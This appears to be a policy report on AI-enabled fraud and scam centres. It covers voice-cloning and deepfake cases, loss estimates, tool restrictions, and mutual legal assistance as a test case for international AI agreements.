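# Cross-Border Enforcement Against AI-Enabled Fraud as a Test Case for International AI Cooperation

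## AI-enabled fraud, scam centres and the question they raise

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which generative AI produces the voice, image, video or text that deceives the victim. A criminal may use voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech from a recorded sample, or a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that presents a false identity or event as real. Much of this fraud crosses borders. The callers often work in scam centres, which range from flats to guarded compounds and where staff, some of them coerced, run fraud at scale. Police can rarely complete a cross-border case without help from another government, and governments now have a considerable record of giving and refusing that help. This record is also relevant to whether states could verify and enforce agreements on more dangerous AI capabilities.

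### A typical scheme

Kim Sawyer, a former university professor in Melbourne, and his wife wanted a cautious investment for their retirement. They clicked on an online advertisement, and a man with a British accent and a good command of financial vocabulary persuaded them to invest. They lost more than $2.5 million. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI*, Gil's article for the United Nations news service, presents their case as one example among many of organised fraud, much of which criminal groups run from South-East Asia.

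This composite case follows the usual course of such a fraud, as police and researchers have documented it. A caller in a compound in Myanmar contacts a victim in Australia, using a script, purchased personal data and AI tools for translation or for a false face on a video call. Over some weeks the caller steers the victim to a trading app that the fraudsters control. The app displays invented profits, and the fraudsters often pay out some real money early on so that the victim trusts the scheme and puts in more. When the large deposit arrives, they cut off access. Some return later, posing as lawyers or police officers, and offer to recover the loss for a fee. These steps follow the account of investment fraud in the *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) by INTERPOL, the organisation through which national police forces exchange information.

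The organiser may hold a third nationality, such as Chinese, and the money may pass through a fourth country. INTERPOL has information on Eastern European networks that sell phishing kits (ready-made tools for stealing passwords and bank details) to groups running scam centres in South-East Asia, which then use networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

Each border in this chain creates a separate legal task. Myanmar, where the scam centre operates, is the host state, and Australia, whose residents lose the money, is the victim state. Australian police have no power to search the compound, so Australia must request mutual legal assistance (MLA), the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence or freezes assets for another state's criminal case. Myanmar's answer may depend on dual criminality, the rule that a state helps only if the conduct is a crime in both states. To try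 the organiser in Melbourne, Australia would need extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect or convict to another state. Myanmar could also deport him under its immigration law without an extradition request, but it may well send him to a country other than Australia.

Money moves faster than any of these procedures. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva, found that fraud networks in Colombian prisons rarely leave funds in one account for more than five minutes. Police can also face short legal deadlines. When Philippine officers first raided one centre in Manila, they had about 36 hours to file charges, an official there told Gil.

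### What scam centres look like and who works in them

The walled compound is the most extreme form of scam centre. Amerhauser and Goodwin, who drew on ten commissioned case studies, also found fraud staff working in prisons, flats, villas, hotels and ordinary office towers.

A typical scam unit in a Colombian prison has one or two guards as coordinators, an inmate who runs the cell block and up to six callers. The prisoners join voluntarily, for profit. One former inmate said a caller keeps about a tenth of the proceeds and the chief about half. They use telephones and fake social media profiles, and the researchers found no evidence that they use AI. Brazilian groups lease small offices for a few weeks, or rent farmhouses through Airbnb and leave within five days, before the police can trace the internet connection. In Nigeria a "chairman" commonly pays the rent, feeds the workers and takes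 60 to 70 per cent of what they earn. Nigerian confraternities in South Africa link cells of up to six people into a much larger organisation.

Larger centres often pass for legitimate businesses. One operation in Belgrade sold non-existent cryptocurrencies from a smart modern office, registered its staff and paid their taxes. In the Dominican Republic, a single tower can hold a lawful call centre on one floor and a fraudulent one on another. Sites such as KK Park in Myanmar are at the far end of the scale. The Centre for Information Resilience's *How Myanmar's scam compounds work* describes parks of this type as resembling gated industrial estates, with perimeter walls, dormitory blocks and controlled entrances. In a UN report of February 2026, which the Centre cites, survivors described armed guards in uniform and walls topped with barbed wire.

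The form of a scam centre affects what police can do about it. A small centre in a flat escapes notice. A compound holds a much larger workforce but is impossible to hide, so its operators need protection from people in power. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that scam centres seem to thrive where corruption extends beyond petty bribery to high-level political protection. The Manila centre that Gil visited was a few hundred metres from government offices, and a logbook from its entertainment rooms listed politicians, municipal officials and police officers among the guests. Operators can also change the form of their centres under pressure, and some in Cambodia appear to have moved from compounds into residential and commercial buildings.

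The industry is still concentrated in South-East Asia. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a publication of the UN's crime research institute, cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of identified compounds are in the Mekong region. But INTERPOL has received reports of new centres in the Middle East and North Africa, Central America and West Africa, and Amerhauser and Goodwin describe large operations in Georgia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Even Palau, a small Pacific island state, deported 22 people over two connected centres in hotels, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026).

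Recruiters lure many of the workers abroad with false job advertisements, and the operators then confine them and force them to defraud strangers. INTERPOL calls this a "dual-victim model", because the worker and the person being defrauded may both be victims of the same group. By late 2025 INTERPOL had recorded trafficked workers of nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 at the start of that year. In the Manila compound, Gil saw a room where managers had tortured workers who missed their quotas.

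The number of coerced workers is much less certain than the usual figure of 300,000 suggests. Amerhauser and Goodwin write that some 300,000 people have been trafficked into the compounds of South-East Asia. Lucente, citing the UN human rights office (OHCHR), first gives "at least 300,000" as the industry's entire workforce there, many of them trafficked, but elsewhere treats all 300,000 as forced labour. Some workers are willing, as the prisoners in Colombia are, and INTERPOL cautions that not every person who commits fraud in a centre is a trafficking victim. An officer who enters a compound therefore faces many suspects, an unknown share of whom need protection. Anti-Slavery International's *Technology and modern slavery* argues that states should not criminalise survivors for offences that resulted from their exploitation. Lucente writes that justice systems have yet to settle how to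 treat such offences.

### How much money victims lose

Published figures for annual losses run from about $20 billion to more than $1 trillion, and much of the spread comes from differences in what each body measures. The FBI adds up the losses in the complaints it receives; its latest totals appear in CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Survey answers from samples of adults were scaled up to produce the estimates in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) and *Global State of Scams* (2025) from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit that brings together companies, police and regulators. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) publishes a range for one region, reported in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected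 Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) and by Thairath Online (2026). The OHCHR figure that Lucente cites is for the operators' revenue.

| Figure | Amount | Coverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI (CyberScoop, HSToday) | $20.9 billion, including over $17.7 billion from cyber-enabled fraud | United States, 2025 | About one million complaints |
| Gallup | $68 billion | United States, 2025 | Survey of some 5,100 adults |
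| UNODC (Koroleva, Thairath Online) | $88.3 to $114.1 billion | Victims in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, 2025 | Regional estimate |
| GASA | $442 billion | 42 markets, twelve months before the survey | Survey of 46,000 adults |
| OHCHR (Lucente) | $64 billion | Scam operations worldwide, per year | Estimates of operators' revenue |

The FBI's total is the only count, and it is based on complaints. Gallup found that victims reported 13 per cent of scams to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The FBI's figure is therefore best read as a rough minimum.

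Gallup's $68 billion is close to GASA's figure for the United States, $64.8 billion, but this is partly luck, because GASA's estimate has about four times as many victims, each losing about a quarter as much on average. In GASA's sample, 558 of 2,500 Americans had lost money. GASA applied that share to 267 million adults to get 59.6 million victims, then multiplied by an average loss of $1,087. Gallup estimated about 15 million victims, which implies an average loss of around $4,500.

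Surveys like these also rely on very few answers. GASA's *Measuring What Matters*, which describes its newest method, uses the example of France, where 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money and represent 2.9 million people. Each stands for about 22,500 adults, so a single answer of €100,000 adds more than €2 billion to the national total. GASA guarded against this in 2025 by discarding at least the top 2 per cent of reported amounts. That makes the total steadier, but it excludes losses like the Sawyers', which are the kind that investment fraud produces.

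GASA's estimates have fallen sharply as its methods have changed, so the decline is not evidence of a collapse in fraud. GASA's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) put the global loss at $1.03 trillion, a figure still in circulation. The following year GASA stopped extrapolating to countries it had not surveyed, cleaned its data more strictly and arrived at $442 billion. It then tightened its definitions again, and the share of adults who had lost money was 9 per cent in its *Global State of Scams* (2026), down from 23 per cent a year earlier.

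The $442 billion covers 42 markets, though INTERPOL gives it as global losses "in 2025 alone" and others have repeated it as INTERPOL's estimate. GASA ran the American part of the survey in February and March 2025 and asked about the previous twelve months, so most of the American losses date from 2024. The total also includes losses to fake online shops, the most common type of scam in the survey, which a lone fraudster can run against people in the same country.

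Thairath Online compared UNODC's range with the $18 billion to $37 billion estimated for 2023 and reported at least a threefold increase. The increase could be smaller, because the bottom of the new range is about 2.4 times the top of the old one. Some of the increase may also reflect wider coverage or better measurement.

Together, the estimates put annual fraud losses roughly in the tens of billions of dollars in the United States and probably in the hundreds of billions worldwide. None of them measures AI-enabled fraud, though the FBI tied $893 million of the American losses to AI, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people.

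### Why fraud might bear on AI agreements

Hardly any government defends fraud in public. Representatives of more than 124 countries attended the Global Fraud Summit that INTERPOL and UNODC held in Vienna in March 2026. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* (2026), written by a delegate, reported a clear consensus on the threat. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Continued action critical to combat fraud* records that Australia joined the G7 countries there in endorsing a call to action. A few months earlier, nearly 60 countries had sent representatives to Bangkok for the launch of a partnership against online scams. Attending such events requires little of a government, and the guest list in Manila is a reminder that officials may profit from what their government condemns, but governments at least share a stated aim.

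States may not agree even on that where AI is concerned. An AI capability agreement is an agreement between states to limit the development, possession or release of specified dangerous AI capabilities. A government could see the danger in such a capability and still want it, for its armed forces or because it expects a rival to keep it. The agreement would need verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies) and enforcement (stopping, punishing or deterring violations). Work against scam centres involves both, since someone has to establish whether a host state really closed a compound and act if it did not. States have less reason to want fraud than to want powerful AI, so cooperation should be easier here, which is why fraud looks like a useful test case.

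The comparison between fraud enforcement and AI agreements tends to combine two claims. The first is that states' record on fraud, including which requests they answered and which suspects they handed over, is evidence of how they would behave under an AI capability agreement. Whether this is true depends on how similar the two problems are in what drives state conduct, such as what a government gains by cheating and how easily others would notice. The second is that joint work on fraud would itself make AI agreements easier to reach or keep, because officials would get used to sharing evidence and governments would see one another follow through. This depends on whether trust between police forces and prosecutors carries over to the people who decide on defence and advanced technology.

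Either claim could be true without the other. States might keep failing to cooperate on fraud for reasons that would also sink an AI agreement, in which case the record would be a good predictor even though the joint work had built no trust. Or fraud might be too unlike AI capabilities to predict anything, while the contacts made in fraud cases later helped the negotiators of an AI agreement. Testing the claim about evidence means comparing the two problems feature by feature, while testing the claim about trust means looking for signs that cooperation in one field has changed how states behave in another.

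## How voice cloning and deepfakes are used in fraud, and who can restrict the tools

Generative AI can supply a voice, a face or a fluent conversation for a fraud, but someone still has to choose the victim, obtain a telephone number or messaging account, and collect the money. Police can arrest the people involved, and banks can block the accounts that receive the money. Restricting the AI tools is mostly up to the companies that develop and sell them, and those companies lose most of their control once anyone can download a tool.

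In October 2026, INTERPOL (2026) began a public campaign about deepfake fraud with three examples: a call from a relative in difficulty, a video call from a colleague who wants a bank transfer, and an online relationship that seems genuine. INTERPOL warned that the tools no longer require much skill or money and can reproduce a real person's face or voice from a small amount of online material.

### The cloned voice of a relative

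A man in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp voice message that seemed to come from his father, saying he urgently needed HK$1 million. The voice and manner of speaking matched his father's. After he paid, the fraudsters asked again, and he kept paying until he had sent HK$10 million (about $1.27 million), his entire savings, according to *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* (2026).

Before voice cloning, fraudsters already called people posing as a grandchild who had had an accident, and relied on tears or a bad line to explain the unfamiliar voice. Cloning removes that weakness, and a recorded message lets the fraudster avoid a live conversation. The fraudster still has to learn who the victim's relatives are, have a bank account ready for the payment, and use a SIM card or hijacked account so that the message comes from a plausible number or profile. Experts advise relatives to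 agree on a secret codeword, because a clone gives the fraudster no private knowledge of the family.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported American losses to these "distress" scams at just over $5 million in 2025, about four times what the man in Hong Kong lost.

### The executive on a video call

The best-known deepfake fraud took HK$200 million, about $25 million, from the British engineering firm Arup. In mid-January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He joined a video conference with what he took to be that officer and other company representatives. Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reported. He discovered the fraud when he followed up with a senior colleague who knew nothing of the meeting.

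The video was fairly simple. Police believed the fraudsters had made it in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024. The employee therefore never interacted with anyone on the screen. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. They also used email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more credible, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

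The fraudsters used AI for one element of this fraud, a convincing imitation of a senior manager's face and voice. They invented the transaction, wrote the messages, decided when to end the call and controlled five local bank accounts themselves. Arup said none of its internal systems had been compromised. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that someone with very little technical skill can copy a voice, an image or even a video.

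Almost two years after the Arup fraud, nobody had publicly identified the fraudsters. The law firm Saunders noted at that point that police had announced no arrests, and the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis* described the case as still open in late 2025.

Investigators in the United States have made more progress against a similar scheme. In November 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three people over the theft of about $129 million from a series of companies. The fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate chief executives, asked accounts staff for help with a confidential deal, and referred them to a lawyer at a large international firm. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that one defendant, Jacob Soall, mostly played the lawyers. He kept a handwritten script,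 "Lawyer Call", designed to stop victims from discussing the matter with colleagues. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) notes that no court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and that one defendant's lawyers deny them.

A live face swap still requires a person on camera. In a separate case, the US Department of Justice alleges that senior staff of a telecommunications company recruited an impostor for a video interview with the human resources department, and that an AI program gave him the face of a former employee.

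Criminals can also run the executive scheme through an ordinary messaging app. Scammers on WhatsApp posed as the chairman of a Singapore-based firm and persuaded its chief executive to transfer $36.3 million, more than Arup lost, for a fake acquisition (IBTimes UK, *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO*, 2026).

### The invented partner or adviser

Romance and investment frauds can run for weeks or months, so most of the work is conversation. Language models can write and translate the messages, image generators can make the photographs, and face-swapping software lets a worker appear on video as the person in them. According to the FBI, AI allows fraudsters to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its recipient. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that staffing no longer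 limits such schemes because of generative tools.

The evidence from actual cases is more mixed. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a triad-controlled syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to draw people across Asia into cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million and led to 27 arrests, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, another reply to the legislature. The syndicate still needed a sizeable staff despite its deepfake tools, as did a Korean deepfake romance ring in Cambodia, whose leaders South Korea tried to bring home.

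Payment records also suggest that these scams still depend on people. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, studied payments into "pig butchering" scams, in which a fraudster builds a friendship or romance and then proposes a fake investment. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, reports that since about 2022 these payments have dropped notably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday. Burns Koven took the drop as evidence that the operators are in East and South-East Asia. If software ran the conversations, a staff holiday should matter much less, although some of the drop could come from victims who celebrate the same holiday.

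According to Burns Koven, fraudsters can buy deepfake and voice-cloning tools on Chinese-language markets that also sell social media profiles, lists of potential victims and money laundering. Remote identity checks, which protect bank accounts as well as loans, are also vulnerable to deepfakes. A Hong Kong syndicate that police broke up in 2023 obtained only about HK$200,000, allegedly by using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans.

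### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. It recorded 22,364 of them, 2.2 per cent of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, 4.3 per cent of all losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

| Type of complaint to the FBI, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
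|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Employment | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19.5 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Business email compromise is the category that covers fake executives who ask for payments. Only 135 of its 24,768 complaints carried the AI label.

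According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the count covers complaints that referred to AI, so the label depends on what the victim wrote. Some of these complaints may concern schemes that only used AI as bait, such as a fake trading robot, which would inflate the figure. Overall, though, the figure is probably too low, because people who recognise a cloned voice usually don't pay, and victims who don't recognise it have no reason to mention AI. Machine-written or machine-translated messages are even harder to recognise.

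The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, and supports this by comparing the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion. This is weak evidence because many of the other frauds may not have involved AI.

The $129 million case is better evidence of under-recording. If the charges are accurate, three people and their accomplices stole that amount from 2024 to 2026, though some victims were outside the United States. Spread evenly over three years, the thefts would be about $43 million a year, more than the $30 million the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

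Court records do not fill the gap, because prosecutors can convict a fraudster without proving how he created the deception. The three defendants in that case face charges including wire fraud, money laundering and aggravated identity theft. Hong Kong police arrested the face-swapping loan syndicate for conspiracy to defraud. According to Saunders, the victim in a civil claim must prove an intentional misrepresentation, reliance on it and a resulting loss. Proving that AI produced the misrepresentation would add work for the lawyers and seldom change the outcome.

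Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023 and had received only three cases by the end of May 2024. Two of these came in the first five months of 2024, when police handled 13,097 reports of online fraud, according to the South China Morning Post. Losses in those two cases came to HK$204 million. Total losses for those months exceeded the HK$1.61 billion lost in the same period a year earlier, so the deepfake cases made up less than 13 per cent of losses and almost none of the reports. Case counts can also be misleading, since police recorded the HK$360 million dating syndicate as a single case even though it had victims in several places.

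beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025. This is about 7.1 times the FBI's figure of $893 million, the same ratio as between their totals for all online crime. The federation seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor rather than measured AI-enabled fraud separately, which assumes that victims under-report it exactly as much as other online crime.

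Records link AI to a few per cent of American fraud losses. The true share is probably higher, but nobody has measured it.

### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

INTERPOL announced in March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The number almost certainly comes from Chainalysis, which published the same ratio two months earlier. Burns Koven presented Chainalysis data showing that scams with a visible link to an AI vendor took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without one.

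Chainalysis searched the blockchain, the public ledger of cryptocurrency transfers, for links between scams and Chinese vendors that sell face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models. Many of these vendors are on Telegram. Chainalysis counted any scam with such a link as an AI scam and used the others as the comparison group.

The $3.2 million and $719,000 figures are revenue, not profit, because Chainalysis did not deduct wages, software, bribes or laundering fees. The comparison group also includes an unknown number of AI users. In a report republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, where it cannot see the purchases.

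A more serious problem is that success may lead scammers to buy tools, rather than the reverse. A large, well-funded operation can afford more tools of every kind. It also makes more transactions, which gives Chainalysis more chances to find a payment to a vendor. The same method produces other figures that are too large to be plausible as the effect of a tool. Scams linked to phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some phishing kits probably sell for under $500, and if buying one multiplied revenue by 688, hardly any scammer would go without one.

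Chainalysis's daily figures also fit the explanation that the AI-linked scams are simply bigger. These scams had a median revenue of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. That is roughly $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. Dividing a median by an average gives only a rough result, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams received many more payments of about the same size. AI may have helped them reach more people, but there is no sign in these figures that it persuaded individual victims to pay more.

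The evidence supports the narrower claim that scam operations seen buying AI tools take in more money than others. How much of the difference is due to AI is unknown.

### Account bans and consent checks

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts used to translate and write messages for a romance and investment scam. It shared its findings with Meta, which linked the activity to a new scam compound in Cambodia. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot's operator promoted Claude as a source of emotionally intelligent messages for romance scams.

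These threat reports are valuable because developers can see a fraud being prepared, sometimes before any victim has complained. They are much less useful for judging how well the bans work, because developers choose which cases to publish and cannot count the misuse they miss. A banned group can also open new accounts or move to a competitor. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that criminals were mostly adding AI to established methods to work faster. If so, a ban slows them down but does not stop the fraud.

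A group can avoid such bans by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The group has no account to lose, and the developer never sees its prompts. Open-weight models translate and hold a conversation well enough for a romance scam, so criminals can use them for the most labour-intensive part of the business, and no company can cut off their access.

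Voice-cloning firms can make a simpler check by asking for proof that the speaker agrees. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six companies' cloning products in a study published in March 2025. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical means of establishing consent and only required the researchers to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made cloning without consent harder. Descript, for example, had the speaker record a statement of consent. Four of the six companies opened an account for anyone who gave a name or an email address.

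The test found that better checks existed and that most of the companies had not adopted them, though it covered only six products and the companies may have changed their rules since. A law could require such checks of every company that sells cloning as a service.

Restrictions on voice-cloning tools would have little effect on software that people run themselves. In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open speech model that could imitate a voice from a sample, with an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark built into the output. Within weeks, Microsoft disabled the code repository because people had used the model in ways the company had not intended. By then users had made copies under a licence that allowed redistribution, and some stayed online.

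### Watermarks and detection

A watermark is a signal that a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise the file as synthetic. China has required hidden labels in AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. Such rules could help a large platform find fake celebrity advertisements, but they do less for someone who receives a voice message that seems to come from a parent, unless the messaging app checks for the mark and displays a warning.

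The absence of a watermark also doesn't prove that content is genuine, because criminals will prefer generators that add none. They can often remove the watermarking function from an open-weight model. Meta researchers noted in 2023 that a user could disable the watermark in the original release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by changing a single line of code. Developers can make the watermark harder to remove by building it into the model's parameters, though a user who controls the model can retrain it.

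Detection software looks for traces of synthesis and needs no cooperation from whoever made the tool that produced the fake. Banks in Hong Kong have tested it in a programme run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator. One participant, Ping An, reported more than 96 per cent accuracy (Liang, 2026, *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*).

A detector's usefulness depends on how rare fake calls are. Suppose it classifies 96 per cent of both real and fake calls correctly, and one call in 10,000 is fake. In 10,000 calls, it will probably catch the fake one but also raise about 400 false alarms. A bank could tolerate this if each alarm only prompted one more question to the customer, but it could not block payments on that basis. Open-weight generators make detection harder, because criminals can modify them and keep the versions that a detector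 fails to recognise.

Detection also has to happen where the deepfake appears. A bank can inspect the face of a customer who opens an account remotely, so it might have stopped the loan syndicate. At Arup, the deepfake appeared in a meeting that the bank never saw, and the bank received only a series of transfers authorised by a genuine employee.

Checks on the payment itself work whatever tool the fraudster used, including open-weight models, because they don't depend on deciding whether a voice is real. A company can require staff to call back any executive who requests a payment, using a known number, or require a second person to approve large transfers. Burns Koven recommended that financial institutions screen payments for likely scam recipients during the transaction. Recovering money after it has been sent is harder.

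### Laws on supplying tools for crime

Some laws apply to the people who equip fraudsters. Section 7 of Britain's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to produce or supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. Hong Kong's government said in December 2024 that the city had no law restricting the use of particular technologies, such as AI, to create social media content. The content must still comply with existing law.

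Laws of this type work best against products with no honest use, because a court can readily infer what the seller intended. In November 2025 Google brought a civil suit over Lighthouse, a kit with hundreds of templates for fake websites that imitated road-toll operators, the US Postal Service and others. A false toll-payment page has no legitimate business use. According to Asia Times, Lighthouse received more than 7,000 deposits and over $1.5 million in cryptocurrency in three years.

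A voice-cloning program is harder to treat in this way. Film studios use cloning for dubbing, and people losing their speech use it to preserve their voices. A developer that publishes an open-weight speech model for such purposes would not normally have the knowledge or intent that section 7 requires, even if criminals later download it. A vendor who packages the same model for fraudsters and advertises it to them can still be liable.

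Enforcement against these vendors has tended to cause displacement, in which crime moves to another place, method or set of victims. Many of the vendors traded through Huione, an online marketplace that held buyers' payments until the seller delivered. Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, and the US Treasury cut Huione off from the American financial system. The marketplace effectively closed, but its vendors continued on other platforms with little interruption, as Burns Koven told the Senate committee.

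### Punishing an act and restricting a tool

Fraud law punishes what a person does with a tool, usually after someone has lost money. Section 7 can apply before there is a victim, but it still depends on what the supplier knew or intended. An AI capability agreement would restrict the tool itself before it caused harm. A state could break such an agreement by developing or releasing a forbidden capability, even if it never used the capability and regarded it as purely defensive.

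A fraud investigation can start with a victim's report. Arup's employee questioned his instructions and found that his superiors knew nothing about them. Police then had five bank accounts and a week of transfers to examine. If a government secretly trained a prohibited model, no defrauded customer would report it, so inspectors would have to look for violations without a lead.

The agreement would also have to cover people who use the technology legitimately. A prosecutor can charge someone who imitates a chief executive without affecting a dubbing studio that uses the same tools, but a limit on the capability would apply to both. Whoever drafts the limit must decide in advance which legitimate uses to give up. No government has made that choice for voice cloning in general, so the record on fraud provides little evidence of how states would behave under such a limit.

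Timing also matters more in restricting open-weight models than in punishing fraud, because a court can order a fraudster to repay what he stole but can't retrieve every copy of a model. Punishing someone for releasing a dangerous capability this way can at most deter later releases.

Voice cloning is especially hard to control because a cloning model can run on an ordinary computer. The AI capabilities that most worry governments may at first require large data centres. If so, governments could restrict them by controlling compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, which is an option fraud investigators have never had.

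## Treaties and requests for evidence

Controls on AI tools stop little fraud, so police mostly have to find the fraudsters, and much of the evidence is abroad. An American email company may have a fraudster's messages, a Thai telephone company may have the connection logs, and a cryptocurrency exchange in a third country may have a copy of the fraudster's passport. In a text available on EU Monitor, the EU estimates that at least 55 per cent of criminal investigations include a request for cross-border access to evidence.

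### One request from start to finish

Suppose a pensioner in Osaka sends $200,000 to a fake trading platform after several video calls with an adviser who used a deepfake to disguise his face. The adviser also emailed her from an account with an American company. Japanese investigators want the messages in that account because they may show who else he defrauded and who gave him instructions.

Police first try to stop the company from deleting the account. Japan and the United States belong to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime that requires each party to keep a contact point open day and night. The Japanese contact point asks its American counterpart to have the company preserve a copy of the data. Preservation doesn't let investigators see the data, but it lasts at least 60 days, which gives them time to send a formal request.

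A prosecutor then drafts the request. She has to describe the fraud, name the offence, identify the account and the period, and explain how the messages would help. To get the content of messages, she also has to meet the American standard of probable cause, which requires facts that make it reasonable to believe the account contains evidence of a crime. Requirements differ enough between countries that Eurojust, the EU's judicial cooperation agency, publishes guides to them, such as *Requesting Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters from Canada* (2024).

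Japan's justice ministry, the central authority for such requests, checks and translates the papers and sends them to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs. Officials there check for dual criminality and for any ground to refuse. According to the website PolicyRisk, they then go to a federal court, which orders the company to disclose the data. The company gives the messages to the American authorities, who send them back through the same offices with any certificate of authenticity the Japanese court needs.

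Some countries add more steps. Under Albanian law, a foreign request goes from the justice ministry to the general prosecutor, then to a district prosecutor, and then to a court that has to approve it. Anyone affected by a search order has ten days to appeal. The Cybercrime Convention Committee, which represents the parties to the Budapest Convention, describes these rules in its *T-CY assessment report* (2014), for which it questioned 42 states about mutual legal assistance.

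The committee found that replies took between 6 and 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the Australian law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. PolicyRisk gives an average of 12 to 24 months for requests involving the United States. The committee's range is more than a decade old, but prosecutors still complain about delays. In a small survey (63 responses) for Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), 73 per cent of judges and prosecutors from EU countries named the length of the process as one of their three main problems with mutual legal assistance outside the EU.

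The Osaka case might therefore run like this:

| Time after the payment | The money | The evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Leaves the first bank account | The victim suspects nothing |
| First evening | Becomes cryptocurrency and passes through several wallets | The victim suspects nothing |
| Day 10 | Launderers have cashed it out abroad | The victim goes to the police, who ask for preservation |
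| Month 2 | Spent | The translated request reaches Washington |
| Months 8 to 26 | Spent | The messages reach Osaka |

The five-minute figure comes from Amerhauser and Goodwin's study of Colombian prison networks. The last row adds the committee's 6 to 24 months to the date the request arrives. The other times are assumptions.

The reply may also lead to another request. According to the Cybercrime Convention Committee, states most often ask each other for subscriber information, such as who was using a particular IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). If the email account was last opened from an IP address in Thailand, the investigators have to ask Thailand who was using it. Two consecutive requests, at 6 to 24 months each, take one to four years.

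Evidence requests are too slow to stop money that moves in five minutes, and banks and police have separate emergency procedures for stopping payments. The delay does more damage to the evidence itself, because companies delete records on their own schedules. In 2024, 41 per cent of the EU respondents found at least once that a foreign company no longer had the data by the time they asked. Another 43 per cent made no such requests that year, so the problem affected about 72 per cent of those who did. A third of the respondents who lost data this way said the loss had significantly affected the outcome of a case.

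The suspects also move. Some Brazilian groups leave each rented farmhouse within five days, and at that rate a group could change address more than forty times in eight months.

The committee found that police often considered mutual legal assistance too slow and complex to pursue, and often abandoned the investigation. Most states could not say how many requests for data they handled, but the available numbers were small. Australia sent 97 requests and received 10 in 2011–12, and Japan sent one in 2013. The United States reported hundreds in each direction. By comparison, the FBI now receives about a million complaints a year.

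Some states suggested to the committee that mutual legal assistance be reserved for organised crime, exceptionally grave cases or losses above a minimum. The average American victim in GASA's survey lost $1,087, a sum that a prosecutor is unlikely to spend two years pursuing in another country. A case of that size justifies a request only after police have linked it to many others.

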